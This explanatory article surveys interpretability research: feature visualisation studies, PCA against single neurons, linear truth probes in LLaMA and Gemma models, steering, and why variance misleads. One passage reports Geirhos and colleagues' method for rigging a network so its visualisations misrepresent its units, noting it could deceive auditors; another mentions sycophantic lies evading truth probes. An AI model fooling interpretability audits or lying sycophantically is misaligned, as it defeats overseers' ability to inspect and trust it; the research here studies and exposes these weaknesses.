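If an image explains a unit, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a new photograph. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Ten people familiar with such networks saw nine images that strongly activated a feature map and nine that had the opposite effect, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The experiment covered 45 feature maps from across the network.

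With synthetic images, participants chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With real photographs, they reached 92% and answered several seconds faster. Without examples, they did little better than chance. A second experiment with 23 people, 13 of them without relevant expertise, produced the same ranking. When participants saw only one example, they scored about 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph. Experts did no better than the others.

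So the synthetic images carry information about the units, but less than photographs found by searching the dataset. The task was also easy, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's range. Real examples also have a natural advantage when the test images are real. Borowski and colleagues defended using real test images by arguing that people want to know how a network treats real images.

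The same group next tested the claim about causes in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). They took photographs that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a plain square. Participants saw two copies of a photograph with the square in different places and were asked which one activated the unit more. For example, someone who knew that the unit responded to dogs' eyes should reject the copy with the eyes covered.

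People who saw synthetic images were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% to 67% for those who saw photographs or a mixture of the two, and 60% for those who saw no examples. The last group could do better than chance by guessing that the main object mattered. The synthetic images therefore helped only slightly and had no clear advantage over photographs, even though this was the task where isolating the cause should have helped most.

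### Images unrelated to a unit's normal behaviour

These experiments measured what people learn from the pictures. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that the pictures don't have to reflect a unit's ordinary behaviour, by building a network in which they did not.

Their method adds a few units to InceptionV1. Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. A small added classifier, E, outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that arise during feature visualisation. The new unit then outputs, in effect,

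A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)),

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, the first term vanishes and A equals F. During feature visualisation, E is 0, the second term vanishes and A equals D. The unit responds to feathers in every photograph, but its synthetic image shows a doughnut. The classifier has an easy job because the optimisation starts from noise and never passes through anything that looks like a photograph.

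Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer, replacing each unit's picture with another unit's. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they made all 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, produce nearly identical images, with no loss of accuracy. That method, which needs no classifier, adds units that stay inactive for photographs and become active only at the unusually high activations that optimised images reach.

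A developer could use such tricks to deceive an outside auditor, but they do not show that ordinary networks behave this way. Geirhos and colleagues therefore ran a further test on the unaltered InceptionV1. They made a synthetic image for each class and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by real photographs of the class. A score of 1 meant the activations were as similar as those from two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant they were as similar as those from photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 for about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only towards the end.

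Some of this difference is expected, because photographs of one class often share backgrounds and lighting that a synthetic image need not reproduce. But the pictures and the photographs activated largely different units in the middle layers, where people most often use these pictures to identify parts of objects.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved, more generally, that knowing exactly which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, is not enough to determine its response to any other image. Two units could both respond most to the same picture of a dog and least to the same grey square, while only one responds almost as strongly to cars. The result holds even under quite strong assumptions about the unit, such as that its response never falls when a pixel gets brighter. But it describes the worst case, and the 82% in the experiment by Borowski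 and colleagues shows that real units are more predictable. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the images to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence.

Real examples have a similar weakness if they all come from the top of a unit's range. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) argues that explanations based only on the highest activations miss much of what a neuron does. It proposes describing each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts and scoring the description by how well it predicts the neuron's activations on new images. Some methods from 2025 instead change the objective of feature visualisation, adjusting the image until the distribution of its activations matches that of a set of real photographs. This should keep the picture closer to normal input, but it makes the result depend on which photographs the researcher supplies.

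### Single neurons or principal components

Most of these tests concerned single units, but gradient ascent works for any direction. Olah and colleagues found that random directions often produced meaningful pictures, though less often than single neurons did. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) measured the difference in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It counted how many visual concepts had a unit that detected them, then rotated the activation space at random and counted again. The number fell by 80%, even though a rotation loses no information. Single neurons are therefore much better candidates for features than arbitrary directions are.

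Directions chosen from the data may be better still. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that the directions of cluster centres in activation space scored higher than neurons on an index of interpretability based on visual similarity. Principal components are also directions chosen from the data, and one group has compared them with neurons in detail.

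In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, an early version of this work, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) made synthetic images for a series of points along each component, so that a viewer could see what changed from one end to the other. They first tried this on 28 hand-made filters that responded to stripes and differed in the stripes' width, angle, and order of light and dark. PCA found the width and the order but missed the angle. Independent component analysis, which does not need perpendicular directions, found all three. In the first layer of InceptionV1, PCA found five of the seven properties that the researchers expected, and independent component analysis found all seven. The researchers judged the pictures by eye and acknowledged the risk of seeing what they were looking for.

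Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, compared principal components with neurons throughout AlexNet. They used real image patches, rather than synthetic images, choosing those whose activations came closest to points along each direction. They judged both kinds of direction on completeness (how much of the layer's activity and function they account for) and interpretability (whether people can make sense of them).

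| Measure | Principal components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Directions needed for 80% of the variance in the first fully connected layer | 42 | 2,782 |
| Loss of accuracy when researchers remove the highest-variance directions first | Greater in most layers | Smaller in most layers |
| How often 22 participants could tell an ordered series of pictures from a shuffled one | More often, on average, in every layer | Less often |

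PCA could not have scored lower in the first row, because by construction no other set of 42 perpendicular directions can carry more variance than the first 42 components. But carrying more variance does not make a direction a better match for a feature. In the earlier example of a layer with two units, the first component carried more variance than either unit but mixed the two features.

The second row is better evidence because it comes from an intervention. It shows that the network depends on the directions with the most variance. But removing a component usually removes more variance than removing a neuron does, so some of the extra damage may come from a larger change to the activations. A fairer comparison would remove the same amount of variance in both cases.

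To assess interpretability, Dey and colleagues tested whether people could recognise a gradual change, but not whether they could correctly say what was changing. Examples arranged along a component that mixes two features would also change gradually, so a participant could order them correctly without noticing the mixture.

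## True and false statements: a projection set against a trained probe

Dey and colleagues started from directions and asked people what changed along them. A researcher with labelled inputs can instead start from a known property and look for it in the activations. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) did this for the difference between true and false statements, using three LLaMA-2 language models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

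A language model splits text into tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) and predicts the next one. The LLaMA-2 models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. In the 13-billion-weight model, the vector has 5,120 entries.

The statements in each dataset followed a fixed template. Examples include "The city of Hanoi is in Poland" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Other datasets covered the meanings of Spanish words, negated statements, and pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or". Marks and Tegmark kept the statements simple so that the models very probably knew which were true. For the false city statements, they chose countries in proportion to how often each appeared in true ones, so that a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other.

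To choose which activations to plot, Marks and Tegmark ran the model on "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and replaced residual-stream vectors, one at a time, with those from a run about Toronto. Replacing vectors over the statement's last word and full stop strongly affected whether the model answered TRUE or FALSE. They therefore plotted the vectors over the full stop, using layer 15 for the 13-billion-parameter model.

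### Where PCA separates true from false

In the two larger models, true and false statements formed separate groups on the first two principal components of these datasets. This was partly because Marks and Tegmark chose statements that varied in little except truth within each dataset. When they used the vector over the last word instead of the full stop, the top components sometimes grouped statements by that word, regardless of truth. They also limited the number comparisons to numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. When the range started at one, the top components mostly tracked the size of the numbers.

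The first component of the city statements also separated true from false in several other datasets, but true and false statements did not always separate along the same axis. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", while in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated in the same direction for both. For city statements and their negations, the axes in the 13-billion-parameter model were opposite in early layers, perpendicular at layer 12 and aligned later.

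Marks and Tegmark suggest that a second feature, close association, explains these changes. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, which makes the feature active in true city statements but also in false negated ones, such as "The city of Beijing is not in China". Suppose that truth shifts the activations by a along one direction and association shifts them by b along a perpendicular one. The average true statement then differs from the average false one by (a, b) in the original dataset and by (a, −b) in the negated one. The cosine of the angle between these differences is

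(a² − b²)/(a² + b²),

which is close to −1 when association dominates, 0 when the two are equally strong, and close to 1 when truth dominates. A plot of the city statements alone would show two clean groups in all three cases.

### How a linear probe differs from PCA

PCA receives activation vectors and nothing else. A probe also receives a label for each vector, here true or false, and learns to predict it. A linear probe calculates

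p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here x is the activation vector, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and p is the estimated probability that the statement is true. Logistic regression, the most common training method, adjusts w and b to minimise the average of log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))), where yᵢ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights and test the probe on statements not used in training. The test matters because a linear probe with more dimensions than examples can usually fit any set of labels, even random ones.

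A probe can separate true statements from false ones even when a PCA plot mixes them together. Suppose a layer has three units that vary independently. The first tracks the length of a statement, with variance 100, and the second tracks how formal it is, with variance 81. The third outputs 0.5 for true statements and −0.5 for false ones, so its variance is 0.25 if half of them are true. PCA returns the three units as its components, in that order. A plot of the first two components keeps 99.86% of the variance, but true and false statements are completely mixed in it. A probe with w = (0, 0, 10) and b = 0 classifies every statement correctly, giving each true one a probability of 0.993 and each false one 0.007.

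Real models are less extreme, but keeping only the top components still loses much of the information. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) collected answers to trivia questions from Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google. They added the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained small non-linear probes to predict whether the added word was right. They measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

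The probe scored 0.76 with all 2,304 dimensions. With only the two strongest directions, found by a method closely related to PCA, it scored 0.58, keeping about a third of its margin over chance. With 64 directions it kept 85%. On a second set of questions, about obscure subjects, the full probe scored 0.65, but a probe with 16 directions did not do significantly better than chance.

### A component that tracks vector length

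The component with the most variance may have little to do with what a text means. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) studied how another Google model, Gemma 3 4B, handles contradictions and paradoxes. Lee started with 17 cases, such as "This sentence is false" and a figure that is both a square and a circle, and wrote five prompts for each: an original statement, three rewordings and a coherent control. The model had to label each of the 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, and Lee recorded the residual stream just before it answered.

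At layer 12, the first component had a correlation of 0.99995 with the length of the activation vector. It carried 92.2% of the variance, which would normally suggest that a plot had lost very little. After Lee rescaled every vector to length 1, the first component carried only 26.1%.

The first principal component can mostly reflect vector length when the vectors point in roughly the same direction but differ in length. Suppose each vector is close to ru, where u is a fixed direction and r ranges from 50 to 150, and the vectors differ by only a few units in other directions. Centring the data removes the average vector but leaves the spread in r, so PCA returns u as the first component and plots each input along it by length. Any difference in meaning has to show up in the few units of variation in the other directions.

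Other networks have dominant components too. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) reports that a few images with unusually large activations dominated the first component in some image classifiers. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the first component carried more than 90% of the variance in layers 3 to 7 of the language model Pythia-160M, compared with about 4% to 5% in untrained copies. The first component's share was 6% after the model's final normalisation step, which rescales the vectors.

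Massive activations are the likely cause in Pythia. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes these as a few entries hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual, concentrated at one token position and nearly constant across inputs. They may not explain Lee's result, because Lee recorded only the last token of each prompt.

Length dominated the plot, but linear probes could still extract information about coherence. Lee trained a probe at each layer and kept all five versions of a case together, so that no probe was tested on a rewording of one of its training examples. The best probe distinguished coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, which is the average of its accuracy on the two classes. Classifiers that used only the number of tokens or the wording reached at most 0.54. A probe trained to predict the model's own answer, again reduced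 to coherent or not, reached 0.92.

The model gave the expected label for only 47 of the 85 prompts and called 58 of the 85 paradoxes. The activations may therefore track the model's upcoming answer more closely than coherence. However, the model labelled only 12 prompts coherent, and the probe's score ranged from 0.75 to 1.00 across the test groups, so 0.92 is a rough estimate. All the coherent statements were controls, so the other figure may partly reflect something besides coherence that the controls had in common.

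### Whether the probe has learned the task by itself

A probe's accuracy may also reflect what the probe has learned more than what the network does. If an activation vector preserves the input, a flexible enough probe can learn any task from it, including one that the network never performs. To measure this effect, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

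They tested probes on the language model ELMo, with parts of speech as the real task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was barely better than the linear one at parts of speech but much better at memorising random labels. This is a good argument for simple probes, although even the linear probe learned most of them. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to this design. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context, but the control task always gives it the same label. This makes the control a simpler kind of task, so the difference between the two accuracies is hard to interpret.

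With true and false statements, researchers can test for memorisation by applying the probe to a new topic. A probe that had memorised facts about numbers would be useless on Spanish vocabulary. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, the probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements correctly labelled over 95% of the statements about Spanish words. Training on statements together with their opposites generally improved transfer, as one would expect if the opposites cancelled the effect of association.

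Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were detecting plausible text instead of truth. They trained other probes on text that contained no true or false statements and ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets in which true statements were often improbable. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. The truth probes must therefore use something besides plausibility. They may still detect what people commonly believe, since all the statements were uncontroversial.

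### How far truth directions generalise

Learning such a direction can help a language model predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false with false, so recognising a false statement helped to predict what followed it. The network first memorised the facts and only much later separated true from false statements linearly.

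Researchers disagree about how general the direction is in large models. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on plain city statements classified those almost perfectly but got nearly all the negated ones wrong. From the middle layers on, the probes worked on both, which matches the rotation in Marks and Tegmark's PCA plots.

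The probes failed on statements that required counting. One trained on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" scored an AUROC of 0.57 when the list had five cities. A probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82, so the activations contained the relevant information, but the first probe's direction did not capture it. Probe directions also depended on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues added the question "Is the following correct?", the new directions for simple facts were almost perpendicular to the old ones.

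Some studies instead probe whether a model's own answers are correct, rather than whether a statement it reads is true. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) did this for seven sets of questions in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. Probes trained on one set of general trivia worked on other trivia sets, but those for biology and mathematics mostly did not transfer. The cosine between the weights of two probes was usually below 0.5. A t-SNE map of the activations grouped the answers mainly by question set and separated right from wrong answers much less clearly. The researchers concluded that each task has its own geometry of truth.

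In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that general and domain-specific truth directions coexist. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but almost completely failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its earlier answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, so a direction that works for all of them exists, even though training on one domain does not find it.

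Ying and colleagues also showed that the ordinary cosine is a poor way to compare probes. Their activations varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. A probe's weights in the remaining dimensions hardly affect its output but still change the cosine. Ying and colleagues instead calculated

(wₐᵀΣw_b) / √(wₐᵀΣwₐ · w_bᵀΣw_b),

where wₐ and w_b are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores, w·x, on the same inputs. It accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Nearly perpendicular weights are therefore weak evidence that two probes detect different things. The transfer failures that Azizian and colleagues measured directly do not depend on the cosine.

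Successful transfer does not prove a shared direction either. Yao, Anand and colleagues (*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, 2026) trained probes on questions from Twitter and from Reddit to tell rhetorical questions from genuine ones. Probes trained on one source reached an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8 on the other. But when probes from the two sources ranked the same questions, their lists of the most rhetorical ones often shared less than a fifth of their combined entries. Some probes gave higher scores to questions embedded in a long argument, and others responded more to the form of the question itself.

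A probe trained on right and wrong answers can rely on cues such as answer length. To remove these shortcuts, Bhandari and colleagues added "True" or "False" to each answer and labeled the example by whether the added word was right, with each kind of answer getting positive and negative labels equally often. On unfamiliar question sets, these probes beat conventional ones in five of six comparisons.

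Non-linear probes beat linear ones in five of the six as well, and Bhandari and colleagues concluded that a single direction misses part of the signal. Their labels could also explain this result. If a layer encoded the answer's correctness along one direction and the added word along another, no linear probe could do better than chance at detecting whether the two matched, even though correctness was encoded linearly.

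### Readable information and used information

A probe can reflect the network's activations accurately and still read information that later layers don't use. Marks and Tegmark tested for this by changing the activations. They gave the model two labelled statements about Spanish words and a third to label. If the third was false, they added the probe's direction to the residual stream at the end of the statement, scaled so that the probe would score the average false statement like the average true one. If it was true, they subtracted the same vector.

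The comparison is between logistic regression and a simpler method that subtracts the average activation vector for false statements from the average for true ones. In the table, 0 means that the change had no effect, and 1 means that the model treated false statements as true with the same confidence it had in true ones, or the reverse.

| Training statements | Direction | 13 billion, false to true | 13 billion, true to false | 70 billion, false to true | 70 billion, true to false |
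|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The two kinds of probe were about equally accurate on the Spanish statements, but in the 13-billion-parameter model their directions had very different effects on the output. The earlier two-unit layer shows how this can happen. Suppose truth moves the activations along (1, 0), with strength 1 for true and −1 for false, and an unrelated feature moves them along (0.6, 0.8). A probe with weights (0.8, −0.6), which are perpendicular to the unrelated feature's direction, ignores that feature and separates true from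 false statements perfectly. But (0.8, −0.6) equals 1.25(1, 0) − 0.75(0.6, 0.8), so pushing the activations that way makes the statement "truer" and also reduces the unrelated feature. The difference between the average activations for true and false statements points along (1, 0), because the unrelated feature cancels out.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) states that, in general, multiplying a linear probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations gives the pattern of activity that the probe detects. In the two-unit layer, the covariance matrix with rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64) turns the probe's weights (0.8, −0.6) into (0.8, 0), which lies along the truth direction.

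A direction learned from likely and unlikely text, with no information about truth, also changed many answers (last row of the table). Truth and plausibility correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so changing the model's estimate of plausibility may have been enough to change the answers. The truth directions had larger effects in most cases, but plausibility could account for part of those effects too.

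Steering adds a direction to the activations, which shows that the direction can change the output. To test whether a network needs the direction, researchers remove it. They replace each activation x with x − ((x − μ)·d)d, where d is the direction, scaled to length 1, and μ is the average activation. This gives every input the same value along d and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

A principal component can also steer a model effectively. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) ran PCA on Qwen 3.5-2B's activations for English and Chinese sentences, then used the language labels to pick the component, out of the first 150, that best separated the two languages. Adding this direction at layer 18 made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random change of the same size.

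Truth probes also contain information that the model does not use. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to break down a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B. Removing latents that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of latents that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. In tests on other concepts, *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large effect on later layers. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved by a median of 17% to 118%, depending on the model.

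Models may not use the most general truth direction. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions and measured its preference for the right answer over a wrong one. Directions specific to one domain strengthened this preference slightly on average, while the general direction weakened it. Ying and colleagues suggest that a probe may build the general direction from specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. They also point out that the general direction came partly from data on sycophancy, which the factual questions did not test, and the direction specific to sycophancy weakened the preference even more.

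## A network that computes two things while its projection shows one

It is hard to know what a plot of a real network's activations leaves out without a list of the network's features. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) avoided this problem in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training small networks to compute features they had chosen in advance.

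Their main experiment used a multilayer perceptron with four hidden layers, the last of which had 64 units. Each input was a list of several dozen zeros and ones. The network had two outputs, one for an easy feature and one for a hard feature. The easy feature was simply the value of one input, A. The hard feature was

(W + X + Y + Z) mod 2,

which is 1 when an odd number of these four inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The rest of the list was random. The second task is hard because none of the four inputs gives any hint of the answer by itself, and changing any one of them reverses it.

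The two features were statistically independent, and the trained network computed both correctly on every test input. It computed each output from the last hidden layer in the same way, by comparing a weighted sum of activations to a threshold. So if that layer encodes one feature more strongly, the reason can't be a difference in accuracy or in how the outputs are computed.

### Equal accuracy but unequal variance

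To measure how strongly the layer encodes a feature, Lampinen and colleagues used linear regression to predict each activation vector from the feature's value alone. They then calculated the share of the layer's variance that these predictions account for. For a feature with two equally common values, the best prediction is the average activation vector for each value. If d is the difference between the two averages, every prediction lies at a distance of ‖d‖/2 from the middle of the cloud, so the share is

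(‖d‖²/4) / (total variance).

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper for neuroscientists, puts the easy feature's share at over 50% and the hard feature's at about 5%. By the formula above, the easy feature's two averages are roughly three times as far apart as the hard feature's.

A plot of the first two principal components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with different values of the hard feature mixed together in both. Someone who saw only this plot might well conclude that the network was doing something very simple. The hard feature appeared on the third component, and each easy feature added to the task moved it one component later. t-SNE did somewhat better. With one easy feature, its clusters also split by the hard feature, but with four, the split was difficult to see.

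Lampinen and colleagues also tested the network using only its top components. With the top two, it still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard feature. It beat chance on the hard feature only when they kept at least four. When they removed the top components instead, performance on the easy feature suffered first.

The researchers confirmed that the network used both features by adding multiples of d to the activations or subtracting them. A large enough change along the easy feature's d reversed the easy answer for every input without altering any of the hard answers. Likewise, a large enough change along the hard feature's d reversed every hard answer without altering any of the easy ones, unless the change was extremely large. Reversing the hard answers took a smaller change because their averages lie closer together. In this network, a feature's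 variance reflects how far the activations must move to change the answer, but doesn't indicate whether the network needs the feature.

Looking at single neurons would give much the same impression as PCA. Most neurons responded to the easy feature, and those that carried information about the hard feature usually carried more about the easy one. A researcher who labelled each neuron by its strongest association would miss the hard feature almost entirely.

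Variance does affect what new classifiers learn from the layer. Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were weak predictors, the classifiers relied on them about equally. As both became more predictive, the classifiers increasingly favoured the easy one.

### Why the easy feature has more variance

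Part of the explanation is the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately. A linear classifier could read that feature with at least 98% accuracy even from the last hidden layer of an untrained network. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest.

To separate the effect of learning order from that of difficulty, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature alone until they had mastered it, then added the easy one. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature quickly came to have more variance than the hard one and still did at the end of training.

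The other cause is that a network can compute a non-linear feature in several ways. The simplest example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network with two hidden units can compute it in at least two ways. In one, the units calculate "X or Y" and "X and Y", and the output subtracts the second from the first. In another, they calculate "X but not Y" and "Y but not X", and the output adds them.

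| X | Y | XOR | Units for "X or Y" and "X and Y" | Units for "X but not Y" and "Y but not X" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

Both versions give the right answer for every input, but they discard different information. The "or/and" version has the same activations for the two inputs in the middle rows, while the "but not" version has the same activations for the inputs in the top and bottom rows. So no formula can convert either version's activations into the other's.

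The table also shows why a hard feature explains little variance. If the four inputs are equally common, each unit has a variance of 3/16, for a total of 0.375. The average vectors for XOR = 1 and XOR = 0 differ by (0.5, −0.5) in the "or/and" version and by (0.5, 0.5) in the other. In both versions, XOR explains ‖d‖²/4 = 0.125, a third of the total, even though the layer only computes XOR. The rest comes from intermediate steps, such as the difference between (0, 0) and (1, 1), which cancels out in the output. A unit that copies an easy feature has no intermediate steps, so the feature explains all of its variance.

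To count the intermediate steps as well, Lampinen and colleagues gave each of the 16 possible combinations of W, X, Y and Z its own label and predicted the activations from these labels. Any function of the four inputs is a weighted sum of the 16 labels, so this method captures every way of computing the hard feature from those inputs alone. A large gap between the two features remained when the network had learned both at once, but it disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature came out slightly ahead. The researchers could do this only because they knew which four inputs mattered, whereas nobody would know which combinations to label in a language model.

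Features present in 10% of the training inputs also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network computed both correctly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the network learns common features earlier because it gets more practice with them. Some of the difference, however, follows from how variance is calculated. A feature present in a fraction p of the inputs explains a variance of p(1 − p)‖d‖², which is 0.25‖d‖² for p = 0.5 but only 0.09‖d‖² for p = 0.1. The feature present in 10% of inputs would therefore explain only about a third as much even if the averages were equally far apart.

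The preference for easy features has exceptions. In perceptrons trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, some training methods slightly reversed the preference, but only at the very end of training. In transformers trained to report several features in sequence, those reported earlier generally had more variance. Convolutional networks that classified simple images by colour, texture and shape favoured colour, the easiest. Residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output, favoured shape, although they too learned colour first. Adding other objects to the images reversed that preference. These effects would be difficult to correct for in a plot of a real model because their direction depends on details of the network and its task.

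These networks were all small, and the researchers designed the features to be equally important. In real networks, the more important features may more often be the ones that account for more variance. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study by Fel and colleagues, which found that simpler features tended to matter more to the decisions of an image classifier trained on ImageNet, although complex features also contributed.

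### Misleading comparisons between networks

Researchers also use activations to judge whether two networks, or a network and a brain, work in similar ways. In representational similarity analysis, they list the distances between the activation vectors of every pair of inputs in each system, then correlate the two lists. Large distances come mostly from high-variance features, so these features dominate the result.

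Lampinen and colleagues compared networks trained on both features with networks trained on only one. The networks that computed both looked very similar to those that computed only the easy feature, and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Even networks trained on the same hard task did not look particularly similar to each other. This fits the XOR example, since two networks can get the same answers through different intermediate steps. In some comparisons, networks trained only on hard tasks resembled networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs more than they resembled each other.

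The same problem can affect methods that don't explicitly use variance. Comparing activation vectors by angle instead of distance gave similar results. Sparse autoencoders may have a similar bias, because they are trained to minimise the squared error of the reconstructed activations, and leaving out a low-variance feature adds little to that error.

The 2025 paper uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, as an extreme example of how little activations may reveal about a computation. A toy version encrypts each number m as the remainder after dividing m³ by 33, so 3 becomes 27 and 5 becomes 26. Multiplying 27 by 26 gives 702, which leaves a remainder of 9, and 9 is also the encrypted form of 15. The computer has multiplied 3 by 5 correctly, but 3, 5 and 15 never appear in its working. Fully homomorphic encryption can carry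 out any calculation in this way and is far harder to break.

A plot of such a system's internal states would reveal almost nothing, even though every step was systematic. This proves that a system can compute with a feature without representing it in a readable form, but it is not evidence that ordinary networks encrypt their activations. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that practical limits of this kind may push trained networks towards simpler formats.

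Giving every direction equal weight, whatever its variance, would not help either. The perceptron has only two outputs, and each depends on a single direction in the last hidden layer. At most two of that layer's 64 dimensions can therefore affect the answers, and the activations alone do not show which two.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

In the post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) turned this difficulty into a general objection to any method that breaks down the activations of one layer in isolation, including PCA, sparse autoencoders and the study of single neurons. They distinguish features of the activations, which give the shortest description of the activations' statistical pattern, from features of the model, which give the simplest description of how the network computes from layer to layer. They argue that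 methods confined to one layer will tend to find features of the activations, and that these need not match the features of the model.

One of their examples is a network that takes two numbers, x and y, and computes a function of them. In the data, x and y always lie on a complicated curve, and this curve appears in the network's activations even though the network treats x and y as unrelated.

For example, suppose a network's inputs x and y are the horizontal and vertical positions of the tip of a clock hand 1 unit long. The hidden layer passes both numbers on unchanged, and the output adds them. A plot of the hidden layer shows a perfect ring with the times in order. The ring comes entirely from the data, and the network only adds two numbers, so the plot is not evidence that the network represents time as a circle.

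Another network could give identical answers for every position of the hand by computing the hand's angle and looking up the result. To tell the two apart, a researcher could test them on (2, 1), a point off the ring. The network that adds the coordinates would return 3. The one that uses only the angle would return about 1.34, the same answer it gives for (0.89, 0.45), the point on the ring in the same direction. The plot looks the same for both networks because it contains only points on the ring.

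### Ten units that approximate x²

In the other example, the network creates the structure itself. A layer of ten units receives one number, x, and the output is a weighted sum of their activations that approximates x². Each unit applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The ten output weights define a single direction in activation space, and only changes along it affect the output. Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that PCA or a sparse autoencoder would probably return ten or more directions, but not the one that affects the output.

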